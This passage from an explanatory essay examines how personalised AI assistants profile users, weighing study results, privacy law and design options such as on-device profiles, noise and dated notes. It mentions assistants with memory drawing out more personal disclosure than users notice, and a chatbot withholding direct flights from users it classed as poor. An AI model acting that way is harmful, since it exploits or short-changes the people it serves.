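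The memory did seem to make people reveal more. Personal disclosures rose from day to day in every group, but faster in the memory group. That group averaged 3.34 disclosures over the whole study, against 3.04 in the group without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as any more intimate. If this holds up, an assistant that remembers Mara may encourage her to reveal more for her profile without her noticing.

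We can learn only a little about Mara's assistant from these results. The chatbots used what people had stated, and the researchers instructed them not to speculate about anything else, so the study did not test inferred traits. It was designed to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations and could easily have missed smaller ones. The researchers also chose the topics, and the study lasted only five days, which is a short time to get to know someone.

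The results are still awkward for both critics and defenders, because they show neither a large loss of independence nor a large benefit. If Mara gains little from her profile, there is little benefit to weigh against its risks. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but their well-being doesn't improve as a result.

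### What the defender can reply

A defender could accept that companies have mixed motives and propose to bind them with a duty of loyalty. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first, and in 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data. Under such a duty, a company could charge Mara for its assistant, as a lawyer charges for advice, but couldn't use her insomnia to sell her pills she doesn't need.

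Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if it earns its money from advertising to them, because its directors also have duties to shareholders. This objection is stronger against a free assistant than against one that Mara pays for. Loyalty also doesn't solve the problem that Williams and colleagues found, since a company can sincerely want to help its users and still train a model that harms a few of them. A loyal company would have to look for those few, because it couldn't identify them from its average ratings.

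The defender could also separate the uses, so that a profile built for advice serves only advice. OpenAI already separates adverts from answers and advertisers from chats, and it says that clicking on an advert adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But when personalised adverts are on, the memory can still help to choose the advert, and OpenAI says its advertising system may also use ChatGPT's personalised answers. An answer that fits Mara well reveals something about her, so a complete separation would have to keep both the memory and these answers from the advertising system.

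The defender's best reply is that refusing to learn about people harms them too. An assistant without a profile treats everyone as the average user, which suits some people much better than others. Someone who has stopped drinking may have to explain this every time she asks for a recipe, or risk getting one with wine in it. Akbulut and colleagues mention education and accessibility among the areas where personalisation could help. They also cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred models trained on user preference data to models without personalisation. This is evidence of a benefit, although people can prefer an answer without being better off for it.

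This reply justifies some kinds of profile better than others. The person who has stopped drinking can ask the assistant to remember that, so the assistant doesn't need to infer it. Inference is most useful to people who wouldn't think to ask. Someone whose eyesight is failing may never request shorter paragraphs, and an assistant that noticed and adapted would help her. But it would also have inferred something about her health that she might have preferred to bring up herself.

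## What should personalised alignment methods do differently?

An assistant that suspects a user is struggling to read could offer her shorter paragraphs instead of recording that her eyesight is failing. She would get the same help and could decide for herself how much to explain. Designers can make several changes of this kind, though most take more effort or reduce accuracy.

### Ask about values instead of inferring them

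Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a questionnaire to fit a model's advice to people's values, without any data about their behaviour. The questionnaire is based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 values, such as caring, achievement and personal security. Each of the 57 items describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The researchers averaged each respondent's ratings for each value and subtracted her overall average, so a positive score means that the value matters more to her than her values do on average.

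Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones far apart. The researchers had language models write 1,501 situations in which two values conflict. In one, a person whose older neighbours depend on them for medicine deliveries, and whose sister has newborn twins, is offered a funded six-month residency to document street vendors. Without personalisation, the model advised staying at home. When given the values of someone who put achievement and independence first, it advised taking the residency.

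A profile can therefore reverse a recommendation, so its source matters. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, criticise an earlier system that inferred values from single remarks. When a parent mentioned forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed, the system inferred that the parent valued power and conformity, though the parent may just have been tired. Kirk and colleagues point to a rule that DeepMind gave its chatbot Sparrow: "do not make assumptions about the user".

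A company that asks Mara questions and turns her answers into scores is probably still profiling her, and the scores are as sensitive as any it could infer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider informed, revocable consent a precondition whether the company asks or infers. Their study measured how well advice matched a questionnaire. It didn't test whether inferring from a log would have produced a different profile, or whether anyone made better decisions. But if the company asked, Mara would at least know what she had told the system and could change her answers.

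Giving feedback takes effort. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that it can become unpaid work for the company, and that this work may fall hardest on minorities, whom the default settings often serve worst. They expect profiling and privacy invasions to be more likely when a system learns about people implicitly, but they expect explicit ratings to reinforce selection bias more, because people rate only what the system has shown them.

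An assistant could avoid most of this effort by asking about values only when they matter. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model sort 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations in the WildChat collection. It classed 92 as requests for personal advice and found conflicting values in 23 of those, or about one opening message in 435. The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or during other tasks. Even so, an assistant that asked Mara "Which matters more to you here, security or independence?" would rarely need to interrupt her. It would need no questionnaire and could discard her answer afterwards.

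### Use only what the question needs

If a system does hold a full set of values, it still has to decide which ones bear on a question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a language model give each value a relevance score, *r*, which is 1 if the value is central to the question, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant. They multiply this by the person's own score for the value, *u*:

*s* = *u* × *r*

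The system picks the two values with the highest *s* and tells the model to give advice consistent with them. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, it doesn't personalise the answer. Suppose Mara has completed the questionnaire and asks whether to take the job at the smaller company. With invented scores, five of her 19 values might look like this:

| Value | Mara's score, *u* | Relevance, *r* | *s* |
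|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Independence | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Achievement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Personal security | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Excitement | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The system picks independence and personal security. Caring is Mara's highest value, but this question doesn't involve it. Achievement matters slightly more to her than security, but is less relevant here. If she asked whether to move her mother into her flat, caring would probably come first.

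In the final test, the researchers tried 132 situations with each of the 152 profiles on Llama 3.1 8B. They then repeated the comparison with another small model, Qwen3-8B, and a larger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The scores are rank correlations with the person's own profile, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| What the model knew about the person | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
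|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| The values picked for the question | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |

On all three models, a few well-chosen values beat the whole profile. The prompt named two values plus up to two others that were relevant but that the person cared little about, as excitement would be for Mara. When the researchers left those others out in a smaller test, the score fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as for the whole profile of 19 values. The comparison favours selection somewhat, because the researchers scored answers only on the values that their classifier had marked as relevant. A stronger model might be better at picking out the relevant values from a full profile.

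These results bear on data minimisation, the GDPR's rule that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. The implication is clearest for demographics. Adding Mara's ethnicity and politics made almost no difference on any of the three models, so a company would struggle to argue that it needs either of these kinds of special category data to fit advice to her values.

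The lesson about values is weaker, because the system must hold scores for all 19 to find out which two matter for a question. The study therefore supports showing the model fewer values, but it gives no reason to think a company could collect or store fewer. Showing the model fewer would protect Mara more if the profile stayed on her phone and only the relevant values went to the company. Even then, the company could piece together most of the profile after a few weeks of questions about work, family and money.

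The best scores for the two smaller models, 0.522 for Llama and 0.593 for Qwen, came from combining the selected values with adapters. The researchers trained one adapter per value, not per person. A company could do the same and switch on the shared "independence" adapter for Mara, without storing any weights specific to her. However, Llama's reasoning got worse with the combined method. An AI judge rated the logic of its answers 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 without personalisation, although human raters saw a smaller drop, from 4.1 to 3.9.

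A product would need to drop the prompt's instruction not to name the values the model is using. That instruction may suit an experiment, but it would hide from Mara why she got the advice. If the assistant wrote "I lean towards the new job because you told me independence matters to you", she could object immediately. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest telling users when a system has tailored content to their values.

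### Keep the profile readable and dated

Liu and colleagues favour written profiles partly because users can inspect and edit them. A pilot study suggests that being able to read a profile isn't enough. Khan, Pennington and Knijnenburg (2026), in *A Pedagogically Demonstrative Model Visualizing the Pathway from Online Interactions*, showed six people aged 15 to 19 a diagram that linked one researcher's online activity to the interests a model had inferred from it, and those interests to product recommendations. The participants understood better how profiling works, but they didn't expect to behave very differently because they felt they couldn't avoid the services that tracked them.

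The study was tiny, and none of the participants saw their own data. Still, it's plausible that a list of conclusions about her would mostly make Mara uneasy if she could do nothing about them. Users need to be able to correct or delete each note, and each note should preferably link to the messages it was based on.

Each note about a user also needs a date. One of the participants had been keen on building computers the year before, and began seeing adverts for computer parts after giving it up. A note that read "interested in building computers, last seen in March" could expire after six months without further sign of interest. A note about Mara's stress at work should expire when she leaves the job. The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes forget things that are still true and have to learn them again.

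### Keep it on the user's device

A company can't use a profile to choose adverts if it never receives the profile. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the whole assistant on Mara's phone, but phones can't run the best models. *Clustering-driven Memory Compression for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) says that on-device models typically have one to three billion parameters and are less able to retain information about a user over time. *From Volume to Value* (2026) adds that a phone doesn't have enough memory to store a record of everything its owner does, so the system has to choose what to keep. This memory limit encourages data minimisation.

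Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, divide the work between a large model on the company's server and a small one on the user's device:

1. The server receives only the question and drafts ten tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The small model, which can read the profile, checks the tokens in order. It accepts a token if it rates it at least 5% as likely as its own first choice.
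3. At the first token that fails, it substitutes its own choice and discards the rest of the draft.
4. It sends the corrected text back, and the server continues from there.

They tested this with two families of open models. Another model scored how well the answers covered what each person wanted to know, from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
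| Large model alone, without the profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| Both together, with the profile on the device | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

Salemi and Zamani report that their method keeps 90% to 96% of the quality available from giving the large model the profile. But the large model achieves most of that quality without the profile. With Qwen, the method captures 56% of the improvement from adding the profile, and with Gemma it captures 43%, so Mara would get roughly half the benefit of personalisation.

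They also measured what the company could still learn. A strong model saw each question and answer, and had to guess a trait of the user, such as religion, occupation or political leaning, from five options. It was right 55% of the time when the server had only the question, 58.5% with their method, and always when the server had the profile. The method leaks little more than the question alone because the question already reveals so much. If Mara asks why she can't sleep, keeping the note about her insomnia on her phone hardly protects her. Rewriting questions before they leave the phone, as Dash and colleagues tried, could help a little, though the subject usually remains. The test used single questions, so it doesn't show what months of them would reveal.

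Some tasks are simple enough to run entirely on the user's device. *YazSes* (2026) describes dictation software that can learn a user's vocabulary from her corrections. Learning is off by default. The software encrypts her recordings and text with a key tied to her machine, and it transmits nothing. It proposes changes, such as adding a word, for her to approve. The paper doesn't test whether this improves accuracy. An assistant could handle Mara's taste in tone the same way, by proposing the note "prefers blunt answers about work" and saving it only if she agreed.

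### Add noise

Sometimes a company wants to learn about its users in general and has no need to know about Mara. She could then send it an unreliable answer. Suppose her phone reports whether she prefers blunt or gentle drafts, but sends the true answer only 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. If 60% of users prefer blunt drafts, about 54.6% of phones will report "blunt". The company knows the error rate, so it can work backwards:

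(0.546 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 60%

With enough users, it gets a good estimate of how many people like blunt drafts, but it can't be sure about any one of them. Statisticians call this randomised response, and it dates from 1965. It satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one record can have only a limited effect on a result. If two datasets *D* and *D*′ differ in a single record, then for every set of possible results *O*, a method *M* must satisfy

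P(*M*(*D*) is in *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *O*)

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives a stronger guarantee. When ε is 0, the record makes no difference at all. When it is 1, as in the example, changing the record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. When it is 5, the limit is 148 times, which is not very reassuring. (A looser version of the definition adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.)

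Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, applied this to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and gender. For each question they took a group's median answer as the label for a model to learn, then randomly changed some labels. For a question with four possible answers, the true label survives with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 3). With 1,500 training examples, this gives:

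| Privacy budget, ε | Chance that a label stays the same | Expected number of changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 787 |
| 5 | 98% | 30 |
| 9 | 99.96% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 99.99997% | 0.0005 |

Their best result on the survey was an average error of 0.0891 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a privacy budget of 16. This was slightly lower than the model's error of 0.0917 without noise. But at that budget the method would almost certainly have changed no labels, so the result doesn't show that privacy can be protected without losing accuracy.

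A second test, on a collection of opinion polls from different countries, is more informative. The similarity between the model's answers and people's was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without noise. With noise, it was 0.836 under the weak guarantee (a budget of 5), which kept about 96% of the improvement, but only 0.748 under the strong one (a budget of 1), which kept about 40%.

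Even the strong guarantee protects only a group's answer to one question, not a person's answers to all of them. Qi and colleagues leave stronger protection for individual respondents to future work. They also made 20 reworded copies of each survey question and describe adding noise to each copy's label separately. Anyone who obtained the 20 noisy labels could probably recover the true answer by taking the most common one.

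Noise is of little use for Mara's own profile, because a profile works by making the assistant's answers depend on her, and differential privacy limits that dependence. If the company used the noisy reports to set each user's tone, 27% of users would get the wrong one. Noise is better suited to the shared reward model, where Mara's choices help shape everybody's answers and someone might otherwise trace those choices back to her. It still wouldn't stop the company from applying to her what it had learned from everyone.

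### Fit the model to groups

A company could avoid personal profiles by fitting one model to each country, profession or age group. Qi and colleagues followed earlier work that does this with survey data, partly because most chatbots reflect Western values. For a user whose culture those chatbots represent badly, a model fitted to her country could be a real improvement, and the company would need to know only where she lives.

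Using a group's median answer risks stereotyping its members, because it hides everyone who disagrees. Training can also exaggerate how much the group agrees. In the polling test, models trained with little noise gave their top answer an average probability of 75%, when the target was 58%, which made the groups look more united than they were. Strong noise helped in this respect, lowering the figure to below 51%.

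A model trained on group data can also leak information about the groups. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on the average answers of different regions, an attacker with access to the finished model had a good chance of telling which region a set of answers came from. This leak may not matter for a country whose poll results are public, but it could matter for a small religious community.

Groups based on taste bring back the original problem, because the company has to study Mara's behaviour to decide where she belongs. AlignX takes this to an extreme by building each of its users from comments by strangers who seemed to agree. Kirk and colleagues expect companies that know little about someone to rely on similar users, and regard this as a form of profiling without consent.

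Mara could instead choose her own group. Kirk and colleagues liken a model that adapts to its user to a tailored suit, and a model the user picks from a range to a suit off the peg. If the company offered a blunt assistant and a gentle one, Mara could take the blunt one, and nobody would have to infer her preference. This stops working as the number of preferences grows. With two options for each preference, suiting everybody would take eight versions for three preferences and 524,288 versions for 19.

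### Limit what may be personalised

Some limits should apply whatever a user prefers. Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers in 2023:

- The company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence.
- That company, or another that builds a product on the model, can add restrictions and requirements of its own. For example, it could require the model to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
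- The user decides everything else, such as whether the assistant is formal or sarcastic.

No tier can override the one above it. The 2024 version keeps this structure and stresses that companies will differ in how they set the middle tier. One company might let a model align with far-right or far-left values, while another might permit only centrist positions.

These tiers govern what a model may write, but the same structure would work for what it may conclude about its user. The law already sets part of the top tier, since a company generally needs explicit consent to infer Mara's health or politics. In the middle tier, the company could forbid its system to store guesses about whether she is lonely or when she is easiest to persuade, and could rule out using her profile for advertising. Within those limits, Mara would choose what the assistant remembers.

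Rules about what a personalised method must give every user matter as much as restrictions on what it may do. Mara should get the same facts about a sleeping pill's side effects as anyone else, even if she likes blunt answers. She should also hear about the same options. In the TalkTuner study, the chatbot left out direct flights when it classified a user as poor.

Kirk and colleagues admit that they have no general principle for deciding what belongs in which tier. They also point out that anyone with enough skill can run a freely available model without the limits, and that too many limits would make customisation pointless. A company that profits from profiles would also be setting the middle tier for itself, so Mara would have to trust it to set strict limits and obey them.

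Models also have limits that nobody chose. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that advice fitted people slightly less well when their main values were personal, such as status or achievement, than when they were social, such as caring or tradition. With the selected values, Gemini scored 0.330 for the first group and 0.375 for the second. The researchers suspect that ordinary training makes models caring and cautious by default.

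### What each choice buys

None of these changes answers all three objections to profiling, and some pull against each other:

| Design choice | Exposure of sensitive traits | Consent | Contesting the result | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask instead of infer | Lower, since the user decides what to reveal | Much stronger | Easy, because she knows her own answers | Takes effort, and people can misjudge themselves |
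| Use only relevant values | Lower in each answer, but the full profile still exists | Little change | Easier if the assistant names the values it used | None in the one test |
| Keep the profile readable and dated | Can be higher, because text states traits outright | Stronger if she approves each note | Much easier | Loses some detail and has to relearn some facts |
| Keep it on the device | Lower, but her questions still reveal a lot | Stronger, since fewer people can use the profile | Depends on whether she can read it | About half the benefit in the one test |
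| Add noise | Lower in shared models, with little use for personal profiles | Still needed | No help | Small with a weak guarantee, large with a strong one |
| Fit the model to groups | Low if she picks the group | Strong if she picks, weak if the company assigns her | She can switch, if she knows her group | Poor fit for unusual people, and stereotyping |
| Limit what may be personalised | Rules out the worst inferences | Clearer, because she agrees to less | Little change | Forbids some helpful inferences too |

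A written profile is the easiest kind to contest but also the easiest for a thief to read, which is a good reason to store it on the device. Adding noise hides Mara's contribution to a shared model but also makes it harder to trace an error to her data and correct it.

### Two assistants for Mara

In the first design, the assistant asks Mara for her preferences and her phone stores them. On the first day, it offers her a choice of tone, and she picks blunt. Her phone saves "prefers blunt answers, chosen on 3 March". The company deletes her messages after answering them and draws no conclusions from them. When she asks about changing jobs, a small model on the phone detects a conflict between security and independence and asks which matters more to her. She says independence. The phone sends her question and that one word to the server. The assistant's answer leans towards the new job and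 gives her preference for independence as the reason.

Mara knows everything in this profile because she put it there. If the company later starts selling adverts, it has no old conclusions about her to use. But the assistant never suggests that going over the next day's work might be keeping her awake, even though she opens it at one in the morning several nights a week. And if she loses her phone without a backup, she has to build the profile again.

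In the second design, the company keeps three months of messages. Its system may draw conclusions from them about tone and particular tasks, but not about health, politics, relationships or general values. After several weeks it shows her a note: "Prefers blunt answers about work. Based on nine choices since March. Expires in November." She can accept, edit or reject it. Occasionally the assistant offers her a gentle draft and tells her it is checking whether her taste has changed.

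This assistant notices more, such as Mara's habit of shortening emails to her landlord, which she would never have thought to mention. When she is thinking of changing jobs, it still has to ask her about security and independence, because it isn't allowed to infer her values. Its weak point is the log, which contains her messages about her insomnia and her mother's loneliness even if the notes leave them out. The company needs Mara's explicit consent to keep the messages about her own health, and she can't consent on her mother's behalf. She also can't check that the assistant obeys its own limits.

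For someone who mainly wants blunt answers, the first design provides nearly everything they need with one setting. The second is worth its risks only for people with many small habits they couldn't easily describe. A company could also combine the two, so that the phone learns Mara's style preferences from what she does but asks her about anything that would change its advice on how to live.
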